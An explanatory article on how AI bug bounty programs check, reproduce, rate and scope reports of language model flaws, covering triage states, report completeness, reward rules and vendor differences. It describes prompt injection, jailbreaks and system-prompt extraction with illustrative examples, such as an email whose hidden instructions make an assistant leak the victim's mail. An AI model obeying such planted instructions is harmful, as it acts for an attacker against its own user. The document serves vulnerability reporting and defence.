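# How AI bug bounty programs check, reproduce and rate reports of language model vulnerabilities

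## What an AI bug bounty is and how a report moves through it

A bug bounty is an organisation's offer to pay outside researchers who find and report security flaws in its systems. Companies have run bounties for browsers, websites and other software since the 1990s. An AI bug bounty makes the same offer for language models and products built on them, such as chatbots, assistants that read a user's email, and agents that browse the web or run code for a user.

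Unlike a vulnerability disclosure program (VDP), a bug bounty pays people for reporting flaws. A VDP tells anyone who finds a flaw where to report it and what to expect afterwards. According to *Bug Bounty vs. VDP* by HackerOne, a company that hosts both kinds of program, a VDP also helps protect finders from legal action and can cover more of an organisation's systems, whereas a bounty usually has set targets and reward tiers. Many organisations run both. CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency, provides a VDP platform on which federal agencies can choose to add a bounty. The agency sets and funds the rewards, and testing stops when the money runs out or the period ends.

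Unpaid reports still need checking, and a second fact sheet from CISA (2024) lists spam screening, basic validation and a first priority rating among the platform's services. AI vendors also keep feedback forms for complaints about what a model writes, and a report of this kind may earn nothing, however much work it took. In mid-2024 OpenAI directed all "model related issues" to such a form and paid no rewards for them.

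### Who does the triage

Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounties for other companies, defines triage in its *Engineered Triage Guide* (2023) as the validation and prioritisation of findings. Its triagers first check that a report is in scope, meaning that it concerns a product and a kind of flaw the program accepts. They then look for an earlier report of the same flaw, and finally repeat the researcher's steps. This order saves work because repeating an attack usually takes longer than checking whether a report is in scope.

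Some vendors triage reports themselves. At Google, a security engineer decides whether a report describes a security bug, reproduces the bug and files it with the product team. A panel then votes, usually within two to three weeks, and can still reject a reproduced report as out of scope, a duplicate or a description of intended behaviour.

Other vendors have a platform review reports first. OpenAI chose Bugcrowd to manage submissions and rewards for its original bounty. A HackerOne analyst explains in the company's *The View from the Other Side* that, on programs HackerOne manages, its triagers remove invalid and duplicate reports and pass the rest to the customer. The customer may then check those reports again. The software company GitLab tells its staff in *HackerOne Process*, a public handbook page, to "trust but verify" what HackerOne's triagers have validated. With a language model,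 two people who carefully follow the same report may get different results.

0DIN, a program run by Mozilla, works as an intermediary and accepts reports about any vendor's commonly used models. A researcher can begin with a short abstract, and 0DIN replies within three business days on whether the flaw is in scope and what it might pay. After the full details arrive, 0DIN aims to validate them within two weeks. Rewards run from $500 to $15,000. 0DIN tries to contact the vendor only after it has a contract with the researcher, and the vendor can then choose to receive the full report. 0DIN therefore decides whether to pay before hearing the vendor's view, and its triagers presumably have to reproduce the flaw from outside, without the vendor's logs.

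### One report, from submission to payment

Suppose a researcher finds that an email with hidden instructions makes a Microsoft assistant send the subject lines of the victim's other messages to a stranger. Microsoft has published each stage of its process for handling reports.

The researcher files the report in Microsoft's online portal, where its status is "New". A triage team decides, typically within two business days, whether it describes a security vulnerability. If it does and it meets Microsoft's criteria for servicing, the report gets a case number and a case manager. The status changes to "Review/Repro" while staff try to reproduce the attack and judge how much harm it could do. This can take from a few days to two weeks. If they need more information to proceed, the case manager asks the researcher for it and requests an answer within three business days.

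After the assessment, Microsoft sends cases that it rates important or critical to the product's engineers, and the status becomes "Develop". It changes to "Pre-Release" when the engineers are finishing the fix and have set a release date, and to "Complete" when customers have the fix. The researcher is then free to publish. Microsoft closes cases that it rates low or moderate, or regards as intended behaviour. The portal also shows these as "Complete", but this does not mean that anybody has fixed the flaw. A separate bounty team considers payment once the assessment is over.

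This description covers Microsoft's products in general. Andrew Paverd, a Microsoft research manager, described much the same sequence for AI reports in the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast episode *Hunting for AI Bug Bounty* (2024). In his account, though, engineers start on a fix while colleagues are still assessing severity (how serious the flaw is). Neither account covers how many times staff try a proof of concept (the inputs and steps that show the flaw at work) before giving up.

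Platforms have their own names for these states. The table lists Microsoft's labels beside those in HackerOne's *Report States* and Bugcrowd's list of submission statuses.

| State | Meaning | Microsoft | HackerOne | Bugcrowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Nobody has checked the report yet | New | New | New |
| More information needed | The triager cannot repeat the attack or see its impact | No label; the case manager writes to the researcher | Needs More Info | No label |
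| Reproduced | The triager has seen the effect | Part of Review/Repro | Triaged | No label |
| Accepted | The flaw is valid and goes to the people who can fix it | Develop | Triaged | Unresolved |
| Duplicate | The vendor already knew of the flaw, or one fix covers both reports | "Duplicate" after the current label | Duplicate | No label |
| Informative | The information is valid but calls for no action | Complete | Informative | Informational |
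| Not applicable | The report shows no valid issue for the program | Complete - NA | Not Applicable | Not Applicable; Not Reproducible |
| Fixed | The flaw no longer works | Complete | Resolved | Resolved |
| Paid | The researcher receives the reward | No label | No label | No label |

"Triaged" means different things in different programs. On HackerOne, it means that someone has validated the flaw. On Bugcrowd, it means that the submission may be valid but still needs validation, and at Google, it means that an engineer has not yet reproduced the report. A researcher who moves between programs can easily think a report has progressed further than it has.

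A report's closing label also affects the researcher's reputation. HackerOne adds seven points for a resolved report, leaves the score unchanged for an informative one, and subtracts five for "not applicable" and ten for spam. If a request for more information goes unanswered for 30 days, the report closes as informative, so the researcher loses no points. When a triager fails to reproduce a real but intermittent flaw, the choice between "informative" and "not applicable" therefore affects the researcher's reputation as well as the reward.

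Figures on how many reports succeed are patchy. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,942 publicly disclosed HackerOne reports, of which programs had accepted 8,542 and rejected 1,400, or about 14%. However, programs have a say in which reports become public, and the collection spans web, mobile and cloud software. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives a much lower success rate for AI products. Of more than 140 reports in the first year, about one in six led a product team to change something, similar to the rate in Google's wider bounty program. Google's figure is probably closer to what a triager sees day to day because it counts every report received, though a valid report need not lead to a change.

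### The parts of a language model product

A language model product has several parts, so a researcher who reports that "the AI" leaked something has not yet located the flaw. The model is a very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Ordinary software around the model controls what text goes in and what happens to the text that comes out.

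That software usually begins the input with a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which users normally do not see. The user's messages and the model's earlier replies follow. Some products add memory, which consists of notes from past conversations that the software puts into later ones. Many also add retrieved content, such as web pages, emails or files the software fetches to help with the request. Tools let the model take actions such as sending a message, searching a calendar or running code. The model writes a request, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the input for the next step. Safety filters are separate checks, often smaller models, that block certain inputs or outputs.

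Instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text. Training teaches the model to give the system prompt more weight than a sentence in an email, but this is a learned tendency that can fail, unlike an operating system's permission check. Microsoft's severity table for AI systems describes the failure as the model wrongly giving priority to text from an untrusted source that contradicts the system prompt.

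The parts matter to a triager because an attack may depend on something in any of them. A screenshot of a conversation does not show what was in memory, which files the software had retrieved or which tools the user had switched on. Triagers also use the parts to help decide who should fix the flaw. 0DIN, for instance, separates bugs in the model from bugs in an application. An application bug must start with a prompt injection and end in an unauthorised action, such as reading data, changing it or running code.

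### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and content issues

In a direct prompt injection, the user types instructions that override the developer's instructions to the model. For example, a shop's chatbot is told to discuss only orders and deliveries, but a customer persuades it to write a poem, which only that customer sees.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads, so that the model acts for the attacker against its own user. A harmless example is a recipe page with an invisible line that makes assistants end every summary with the word "marmalade". If the line instead told the assistant to forward private email, the same mechanism would be one of the most serious flaws that these programs handle. OpenAI (2026) calls it third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent.

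A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its developer has trained or configured it to refuse. A minor example is getting a chatbot to swear, when it normally wouldn't, by presenting the request as a scene in a play. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a set of forbidden questions. Jailbreaks differ from direct injections, which override the developer's instructions, but both come from the user and one input can be both.

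A content issue is a harmful, false or offensive output that doesn't breach another person's data, account or permissions. It can occur without an attacker, as when a chatbot names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Jailbreaks often lead to content issues too. 0DIN pays for some jailbreaks, while OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes them.

Vendors use these terms differently. Google (2023) groups injections and jailbreaks together as "prompt attacks", and Microsoft at first used the term "command injection". Triagers do better to judge a report by the effect it describes than by the name the researcher gave it.

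### Why the same steps may give a different result

Triagers usually assume that the same steps give the same result. Most software does behave the same way given the same code, data and input, except for bugs that depend on split-second timing, so when a triager follows the steps and nothing happens, the researcher has probably left something out or made a mistake. Bugcrowd rejects a submission as "Not Reproducible" when the flaw does not appear from the information given, and HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* makes reproducibility a condition of payment. However, language model products commonly pick each token by a weighted random draw, and their output can vary for other reasons too, so the same input can produce a leak on one run and a refusal on the next. A run here is one attempt at the proof of concept from a defined starting state. If an attack succeeds in three runs out of ten,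 a triager who tries it once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail. One failed attempt is therefore poor evidence that the report is wrong or, after a fix, that the fix works.

### A short history

According to Mozilla's *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility*, Netscape launched the first bug bounty in the mid-1990s, for its Navigator browser. Two security companies, iDefense in 2002 and TippingPoint in 2005, set up programs that bought flaws in other companies' software. 0DIN has since applied this arrangement to AI.

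Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (August 2023) added three categories to the company's existing scheme: manipulating a model's response to a single request, manipulating the model during training, and inferring confidential information from its outputs. Inserting text into a prompt counted only if it substantially changed the model's behaviour, and a manipulated response that only the attacker saw was out of scope. Two months later, Microsoft launched a bounty of up to $15,000 for flaws in AI-powered Bing, including the versions in its Edge browser and the Skype mobile app.

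Google published its criteria for AI bug reports on 26 October 2023. They covered prompt attacks, extraction of training data, hidden manipulation of models, inputs that cause misclassification, and theft of a model's design or weights. Google sent reports of factual errors and of jailbreaks in a user's own session to a separate channel.

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI opened a safety bounty, separate from its security bounty, for risks of abuse and harm that do not meet the definition of a security vulnerability. The teams running the two programs can pass reports from one to the other. SecurityWeek put the safety bounty's top reward at $7,500, for consistently reproducible flaws of high severity. The security bounty pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, November 2026).

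For third-party prompt injection, OpenAI's safety bounty also requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The 2023 rules gave no such number. For some kinds of attack, Google asked for behaviour that an adversary could "reliably trigger", and Microsoft asked for altered inputs that "consistently" led to wrong outputs.

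## Checking that a report is complete

A triager cannot apply a reproducibility rule such as OpenAI's 50% until someone can attempt a run. In the completeness check, the triager therefore asks whether someone who was not there could repeat the steps and see the claimed effect. Leaving out one setting can make a report of a real flaw fail this check, and a fluent report of an imaginary flaw can pass it, at least until someone tries the steps.

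### What the triager needs to know

A triager may have to recreate any part of the product that shaped the output. This can take a lot of work, as in the earlier example of the email that leaks subject lines.

The triager first has to open the right product on the right surface, which may be the website, phone app, browser sidebar or API (the interface programs use to call a model). The same model can run behind all of these with different system prompts, tools and filters, so an attack that works in the phone app may fail on the website. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 forms and schemes for reporting AI flaws and consulted people who receive the reports. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the location, which can affect the laws that apply. Most of the forms had a field for the model's name but left the other details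 to free text or omitted them.

Many chat products show users a product name but not the model version, and vendors can change a model, its system prompt or its filters without announcing it. The date, time and time zone of the test let the vendor look up what was running. Without them, a triager who fails to reproduce a reported flaw a week later can't tell whether it has disappeared or never existed.

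The type of account matters because a work account, unlike a personal one, may have access to company files and be subject to an administrator's policies. It can also determine which program a report belongs to. Microsoft's bounty for Copilot, its consumer assistant, covers tests on personal accounts. A separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook and other office software, required a work or school account.

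The report should include the full conversation as text, with both sides' messages in order, because a prompt that worked after ten other messages may not work on its own. It should also include whatever the model read. In the example, the triager needs the original email file, because copying only the visible words into the report would lose the hidden ones. If the model read a web page, the report should include a saved copy, since the page's owner can change it later.

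If the researcher's assistant could send email and the triager's can't, the triager will see harmless output and conclude that the attack fails. A report should list the tools that were switched on, the permissions they had and any confirmation prompts the user approved. Memory and custom instructions (standing preferences that a user sets for all conversations) can make an attack seem to work more widely than it does. A researcher who has spent a week attacking an assistant may have an account full of notes from those sessions, and the attack may work only there. In its *Bounty Program Guidelines*, Microsoft asks for steps that work "on a fresh install". For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is a new account with empty memory and no custom instructions.

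Sampling settings control how the model randomly picks each token. The best known is temperature. Raising it makes unlikely tokens more common. Researchers who use an API can often set and record these values, but people who use a chat window usually can't see them, so a program can only ask for them "if known".

The report should also give the number of runs tried and the number that succeeded, counting failed runs even though they make the report look weaker. A triager who has just seen two failures can then judge whether they contradict the report, which is possible if it says "three runs out of ten" but not if it only says "it works". A later section covers how to interpret such counts.

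Finally, the triager needs to know the claimed harm, meaning who loses what and to whom. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft also asked researchers how they expected the system to behave. This is useful for language models because an assistant that follows an instruction in an email may be doing what its user wanted. A triager who is told only that the assistant "obeyed the email" can reproduce the output exactly and still not know what was wrong with it.

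### Screenshots, shared links and conversation IDs

Researchers often send a screenshot instead of all this. Screenshots are easy to fake because anyone can edit a web page's text in their browser before taking one. Even a genuine screenshot shows only one run, which the researcher chose because it worked. It may also cut off earlier messages, and the triager has to retype the prompt from it, losing any characters that don't show on screen.

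Many chat products also let users publish a conversation at a link. The vendor hosts the page, which makes the text harder to forge, but the page may leave out memory, custom instructions, attached files and tool activity. For example, if a user's custom instructions tell the model to answer any question about the weather with a made-up password, a page that omits them would show an innocent question followed by what looks like a serious leak. The researcher can also delete the page, and until then anyone with the link can usually read an attack that still works.

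A conversation ID is better evidence because it points the vendor to its own record of the conversation. Under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, researchers type "/id" in the chat to get the ID, then paste it into the "Steps to reproduce" section of the report. Microsoft also wants a description of the attack vector, the route by which the attack reaches its target, such as an email that the victim asks Copilot to summarise. It phrases both as requests, but reserves the right to reject submissions that don't meet its criteria.

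The Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty, open from 17 February to 18 March 2026 to participants in a live hacking event, also required researchers to click the "thumbs down" button under the reply and enter "MSRC report" and the conversation ID in the feedback box. MSRC is the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles the reports. Microsoft gives no reason for this step. Perhaps its staff can't open conversations on work accounts as easily unless the user sends them in.

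Microsoft doesn't publish what its staff can see with a conversation ID. Presumably they can find the messages, the time and the model that answered, so the researcher wouldn't have to get those details right. But each ID covers only one conversation, so a researcher who claims three successes in ten runs should send all ten IDs. IDs are of little use to an outside intermediary such as 0DIN. The vendor may also delete old records, and its logs may not include the web page or email as the attacker wrote it. Even a perfect record only shows that something happened once, so the triager still has to reproduce it.

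### Microsoft's Complete and Not Complete ratings

Microsoft (2026) announced that it would rate reports across its bounty programs as either "Complete" or "Not Complete", a rating that affects pay. According to SecurityWeek, the company's bounty for .NET, its software development platform, already used these labels. The change applies to reports that arrive from 8 a.m. Pacific Time on 20 October 2026. Older reports keep the low, medium and high quality levels defined in Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC*. The table compares the two schemes.

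| What the report contains | Low | Medium | High | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of vulnerability | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Affected component | Required | Required | Required | Required when applicable |
| Target environment and version | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Output from a successful reproduction | Required | Required | Required | Depends on the type of vulnerability |
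| Proof of concept | Required | Reliable and minimised | Reliable and minimised | Reliable and minimised |
| Technical analysis, with the root cause where possible | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Attacker, prerequisites and triggering conditions | Only how to configure the target | Only how to configure the target | Also timing and other constraints | Required |
| What an attacker could accomplish | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required |

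"Complete" is therefore close to the old "high" level but requires a fuller account of the attack's conditions and impact. Microsoft says the supporting evidence varies by product area and directs researchers to a separate page, *Requirements for Complete Vulnerability Reports*. A report missing any required element is rated "Not Complete", so a report with a reliable proof of concept but no analysis, previously rated "medium", now gets the same rating as one that lacks nearly everything.

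Throughout the Copilot reward table, a Not Complete report earns a tenth of what a Complete one earns. For critical "inference manipulation", Microsoft's term for manipulating a model's response to a request, Microsoft pays $8,000 for a Complete report and $800 for a Not Complete one. The Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty, which still used the old levels, paid $8,000, $5,000 or $2,000 for the same kind of flaw. In every row of the new Copilot table, a Complete report of a moderate flaw earns more than a Not Complete report of a critical one. Microsoft assesses severity separately from completeness, so a badly documented critical flaw should still get urgent attention.

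Under a separate rule, Microsoft's guidelines class a submission below a minimum bar as "incomplete" and ineligible for any bounty. If a product's own terms conflict with the guidelines, the product's terms apply. "Not Complete" probably describes a usable report with a gap, and "incomplete" one that Microsoft can't use at all, but Microsoft decides which label applies. A fixed list of elements may at least make its decisions more consistent. In ordinary bug bounties, Zheng and colleagues found that reporters with high reputations got better outcomes even for nearly identical reports.

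Microsoft wrote these requirements for all its products, and some are hard to apply to language models. The older definition required a "reliable" proof of concept to "reproduce reliably within a reasonable period of time" but set no success rate. Some conventional flaws depend on timing and need several attempts, so this wording arguably covers a prompt that works three times in ten, if each run takes a minute. A triager may disagree, which is another reason for researchers to state the run counts.

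A "minimised" proof of concept contains nothing redundant. A researcher can often work out that a line in a program does nothing, but a sentence in a prompt that looks irrelevant may raise the success rate. The only way to find out is to remove it and run the prompt many more times. The counts in the report should come from the shortened version, since that is what the triager will try.

The root cause is even harder to report, because an outsider can't inspect a commercial model's weights or, usually, its system prompt. Academic researchers raised this problem with Longpre and colleagues about a field for the factors responsible for a flaw, since a reporter may have no way of knowing whether training data or a system prompt caused it. Microsoft asks for the root cause only "to the extent possible". A fair analysis of an indirect prompt injection would name the untrusted content, the action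 the model took and the permission that allowed it, without guessing at what happened inside the model.

Microsoft bases its rating of a report's completeness on the initial submission. Its staff may still ask questions, and Microsoft promises "reasonable efforts" in its FAQ to clarify incomplete submissions, but under the stated rule a good answer doesn't change a Not Complete rating to Complete. Microsoft also gives the bounty for a flaw to the first eligible submission. A researcher who spends two days on repeat runs may lose the whole reward to someone faster, but one who files immediately may get only a tenth of it. If a report lacks a working exploit and the researcher supplies one within 90 days, Microsoft may pay more, though it doesn't have to.

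The label also can't rest wholly on a check made before reproduction. A triager can quickly see that a report has a section headed "Steps to reproduce", but somebody has to try the steps to find out whether they are accurate and the proof of concept is reliable. A sound process would therefore check for missing elements when the report arrives and settle the label after the reproduction attempts.

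### FLARE-AI

Microsoft's rules serve one vendor, whereas FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system that Longpre and colleagues presented in June 2026, is meant for flaws in any company's AI. Reporters fill in one form and can download the report without the system storing it, or send it to several developers, incident databases and coordinating bodies at once. It covers security flaws as well as unintended harms, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice.

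Reporters first answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The answers determine which later questions appear, so a person reporting an accident doesn't have to describe an attacker. Another opening question is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the system blocks the normal submission and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The program must not ask for the full conversation in this case.

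A FLARE-AI report has six required fields: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the class of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and a timestamp. The full form has up to 30 fields. The optional fields include session identifiers that let the vendor find the logs, steps to reproduce, statistical validation, evidence files and whether the flaw is already public. A valid report can therefore contain nothing that would let a triager repeat the behaviour. This makes sense because the system also accepts reports of accidents, which may be impossible to repeat, but a bounty program that adopted the form would have to make some of the optional fields compulsory.

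The survey behind the design also shows how much programs differ. The table gives its counts for FLARE-AI and six existing forms, most of which the team examined in the second half of 2025. The US research organisation MITRE runs MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

| Form | Required fields | All fields | Kinds of information covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | 11 |
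| Anthropic, through HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| Google's AI bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 |
| 0DIN | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

The number of fields on a report form is a poor guide to how much a triager will learn from it. OpenAI's form has seven fields and covers 11 kinds of information, while Anthropic's has up to 20 fields and covers 10.

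A field can be filled in and still not give a usable answer. Longpre and colleagues include a sample report about an attack that recovered part of a model's weights. It lists the affected system as GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the description gives results for two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The sample only illustrates the file format, but a triager who received it would have to ask the reporter which models were affected.

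There is little evidence yet that FLARE-AI works. Between June and August 2025, the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Bugcrowd and HackerOne. The security researchers among them used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. They encountered ambiguous terms, fields with no "unknown" option and no place to explain uploaded files, and the team changed the form in response. This feedback is useful for design, but the team did not compare the form with another one. Longpre and colleagues leave the effect on reporting rates and triage speed to future work.

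### Long forms against follow-up questions

In those consultations, people who report flaws wanted short forms, while people who receive the reports wanted more detail. Security researchers warned that too many required fields would lead to fewer reports. That is plausible, but Longpre and colleagues don't measure how many people abandon a form at each length.

How much detail a report form should ask for probably depends on who is reporting. An ordinary user reporting alarming chatbot behavior gains nothing from filling in a thirtieth field. A researcher who has found a critical Copilot flaw could lose $7,200 if the report isn't judged Complete, and can reasonably spend an afternoon on it. But the researcher might spend that afternoon on a flaw the program doesn't cover. 0DIN reduces that risk by letting researchers send a short abstract first, but this doesn't fit easily with Microsoft's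 rule of judging the first submission.

Follow-up questions also have drawbacks. The triager has to put the case aside and pick it up again, and the researcher may take days to reply or never reply. With a language model, the information may also be gone by the time the triager asks for it. The vendor may have replaced the version that was running, and the researcher may have cleared the assistant's memory or lost the web page it read.

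This suggests that a program should require whatever information will be hard to recover later: the surface, the time, the full conversation, the content the model read, the state of its memory and tools, and the run counts. It can ask later about the root cause or the policy that the output broke, because those answers won't change much. An "unknown" option also helps, because a reporter who must enter a model version may guess, and a wrong version can waste more of the triager's time than a blank.

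Software can automatically collect much of the information that might later be lost. Microsoft's portal already guides researchers through what its staff need to reproduce an issue, and its conversation IDs save researchers some copying. Several developers asked Longpre and colleagues for a more automatic way to submit the session than a text box, such as a generated link. A "report this conversation" button that attached the model version, active tools and retrieved files would shorten the form and reduce the triager's follow-up questions. It would still miss whatever happened outside the vendor's systems, so the researcher would have to supply the original email and the number of times the attack failed.

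## Deciding whether the reported behaviour is in scope

A report can contain everything a triager needs and still concern something the program doesn't cover. Programs publish their rules as lists of what they accept and exclude. Five questions cover most of what those lists contain:

1. Does the program cover the product?
2. Whose component is at fault?
3. Does the attack harm anyone other than the attacker?
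4. Is the problem a security flaw, a safety flaw or a content issue?
5. Does the vendor already know about it?

The first answers are provisional. The third and fourth questions depend on the attack's effect, and the triager has only the researcher's word for that effect until someone reproduces the attack.

### Which products a program covers

Microsoft's Copilot bounty covers the consumer assistant on its own websites, in the Edge browser, in Windows, in phone apps, and on WhatsApp and Telegram. Microsoft removed Bing's generative search from the list in March 2025 because its page redirected to Copilot, and in October 2025 it removed a paid version that it no longer offered. A report outside this bounty may still earn an award under the company's Standard Award Policy, so a triager should check the other programs before closing it.

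Google opened a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced it in *How we're securing the AI frontier* as a single set of rules for issues previously covered by several reward tables. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, an issue is in scope if interaction with a language model or other generative AI is an integral part of it. An ordinary web flaw on a page that happens to host a chatbot would presumably go to another Google program.

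The reward also depends on the product. Google sorts its products into three tiers, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. A report of an attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 for a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini app, and up to $15,000 for a standard one such as AI Studio, Google's tool for developers.

Some bounties cover a single model in a single product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a restricted program for jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information, accepted only attacks on GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app, so the same prompt used in ChatGPT would not have qualified.

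### Whose component is at fault

Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. However, the Copilot bounty covers "third-party and open-source components included in the service", and a model built into Copilot seems to be one. The two rules are easier to reconcile if the triager asks which company could stop the attack.

In the example of the email that leaks subject lines, the model may obey hidden text because of how OpenAI trained it. But Microsoft decides which messages the assistant can read, which tools it can use and whether it must ask before sending anything. Microsoft could therefore block the leak without changing the model, so the report should go to Microsoft. A jailbreak that works on the same model directly through OpenAI's API should be reported to OpenAI.

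Microsoft's bounty program refers researchers who jailbreak an OpenAI model to OpenAI, whose public bounties exclude jailbreaks. Each rule makes sense for the company that wrote it, but together they leave these researchers with no public program that pays for their reports.

An assistant may also use a third party's tool, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside services. OpenAI accepts reports about MCP risks only if the testing complied with the third party's terms of service. If the tool itself is faulty, its maker needs a report too.

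A harder case is one prompt that works on several vendors' models. This happens often enough for 0DIN to have a reward category for "cross-model bypasses", according to the product directory CyberSecTools. Every affected vendor should receive a report, because each has to change its own training or filters. The researcher should give separate run counts for each product and tell each vendor that others are affected. The researcher should also try to agree on one publication date with all of them, because the first vendor to publish would otherwise expose the rest.

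A researcher can't assume that the first vendor they report to will warn its competitors. In its policy on assigning public identifiers to security flaws, OpenAI (2025) promises not to disclose a report outside the company and "relevant partners". That protects the researcher, but it also means a triager who recognises that a flaw affects other vendors should ask the researcher before contacting anyone else.

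Someone who doesn't want to write five reports can use FLARE-AI, which can send one report to several developers, or 0DIN, which can approach a vendor for the researcher. Ordinary software security also has external coordinators, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) describes as third parties that broker contact between finder and vendor. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses them when it finds flaws in other people's software. From January 2027 it will aim to call one in if a maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days. A coordinator could also broker contact over a flaw shared by several models, but it would need the expertise to judge the flaw.

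### Who the attack harms

Microsoft's Copilot bounty excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. Under this rule, a customer who gets a shop's chatbot to write a poem would not earn a reward. If the customer could make the chatbot send the poem to other shoppers, the triager would have to work out what else an attacker could send them.

Google has made a similar distinction since 2023. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which governed AI reports until October 2025, accepted reports of injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or assets, but not reports of jailbreaks in a user's own session.

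SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine both list "prompt injections" as out of scope for Google's newer program. Taken literally, this would exclude the email attack. But SecurityWeek also reports that Google pays for attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval, and hidden instructions are an obvious way to cause such a leak. Google probably means to exclude injections whose only result is unwanted text. A triager who closed every report with "prompt injection" in its title would reject some of the flaws the program is meant to find.

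A vulnerability may harm the vendor. OpenAI's safety bounty covers outputs that reveal proprietary information about how its models reason. It also covers ways to evade an account ban, get past controls on automated use or manipulate the signals that mark an account as trustworthy. Google pays for reports of ways to steal a model's parameters. These cases don't directly harm other users, so a triager who looks only for harm to another user will wrongly reject them.

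Vendors disagree most clearly about whether extracting a system prompt counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft says it does not, however it is done. Google's older rules accepted it only when the prompt contained sensitive information. 0DIN pays $2,500 for it, according to CyberSecTools. Microsoft's position makes sense if developers assume that users will eventually read the system prompt, and so don't put secrets in it. A triager should still read the leaked text, since a working password in it would be a separate and more serious problem.

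### Security flaws, safety flaws and content issues

A security flaw lets an attacker read, change or do something without permission. The meaning of "safety" is less settled, so programs can label the same attack differently. OpenAI's safety bounty covers attacks that hijack an agent and make it leak a user's data, while Microsoft classifies them as security vulnerabilities and can rate them critical.

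OpenAI's security bounty covers flaws that give users access to data or features beyond their permissions. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, a report to the safety bounty must describe a design or implementation problem in an active product that an attacker could use to cause material harm, and there must be a clear set of steps that would address the problem. OpenAI won't pay for suggestions that amount to "general product improvements".

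When OpenAI's teams move a report between its security and safety bounties, the reward it can earn also changes. The gap widened when OpenAI raised its security rewards, on 2 November 2026 according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. In OpenAI's example, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rose from $6,500 to $51,577, including bonuses. The safety bounty opened with a top reward of $7,500. Pogorelec reports higher security rewards and new bonuses in November, but mentions no change to what either bounty accepts.

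The category can also determine whether a flaw receives a CVE ID, the standard public identifier for a security vulnerability. OpenAI's CVE policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and other problems of model behaviour, which OpenAI directs to other reporting channels.

Google distinguishes security vulnerabilities from abuse risks, which often come with useful features and require limits on misuse. For example, a feature that lets people find their friends by uploading contacts needs a limit on lookups, because a spammer could otherwise use it to build a database of users. A single panel now considers both kinds of report and pays the higher of the two possible rewards, so choosing the wrong category doesn't reduce a researcher's reward. Content issues remain outside the program, and Google asks users to report them through the product's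 feedback button.

Microsoft accepts content issues through the same portal as security reports, under the heading "AI derived harm". Its staff classify each issue as in or out of scope for investigation but don't give it a severity rating. They consider how detailed the model's response was, whether the information was already available and how the user interacted with the model. An issue that is in scope for investigation may still earn no bounty, because the Copilot bounty program lists content issues among the reports that typically earn nothing. Microsoft's security team does not accept reports of child sexual abuse material and directs people to separate reporting tools.

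The table shows where two common kinds of report go. Anthropic's entries come from the two cases discussed below.

| Organisation | Injection that steals a victim's data | Ordinary jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety bounty | No public bounty; restricted programs for some subjects |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Copilot bounty | Researcher portal, usually unpaid |
| Google | AI bounty | Feedback button in the product |
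| Anthropic | In scope for reports through HackerOne | Separate bounty for jailbreaks related to hacking |
| 0DIN | Paid, at a level that depends on the effect | Paid, from $500 |

### Flaws the vendor already knows about

Bounties generally don't pay for flaws the vendor already knows about, and with language models this exclusion can cover a whole class of attack. Microsoft's Copilot rules exclude "patterns or categories" for which the company is investigating broad mitigations. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about these attacks, noted that Google's page for its programming tool, Antigravity, listed data theft and code execution through injection of the browser agent as known issues, so new examples earned no bounty.

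A public list of known issues saves researchers wasted work, but it also gives them less reason to look for worse versions of a listed attack before the vendor fixes it. A triager should check that a new report matches the listed issue, because an attack that needs no click may deserve attention even if the vendor has already listed a version that requires a click.

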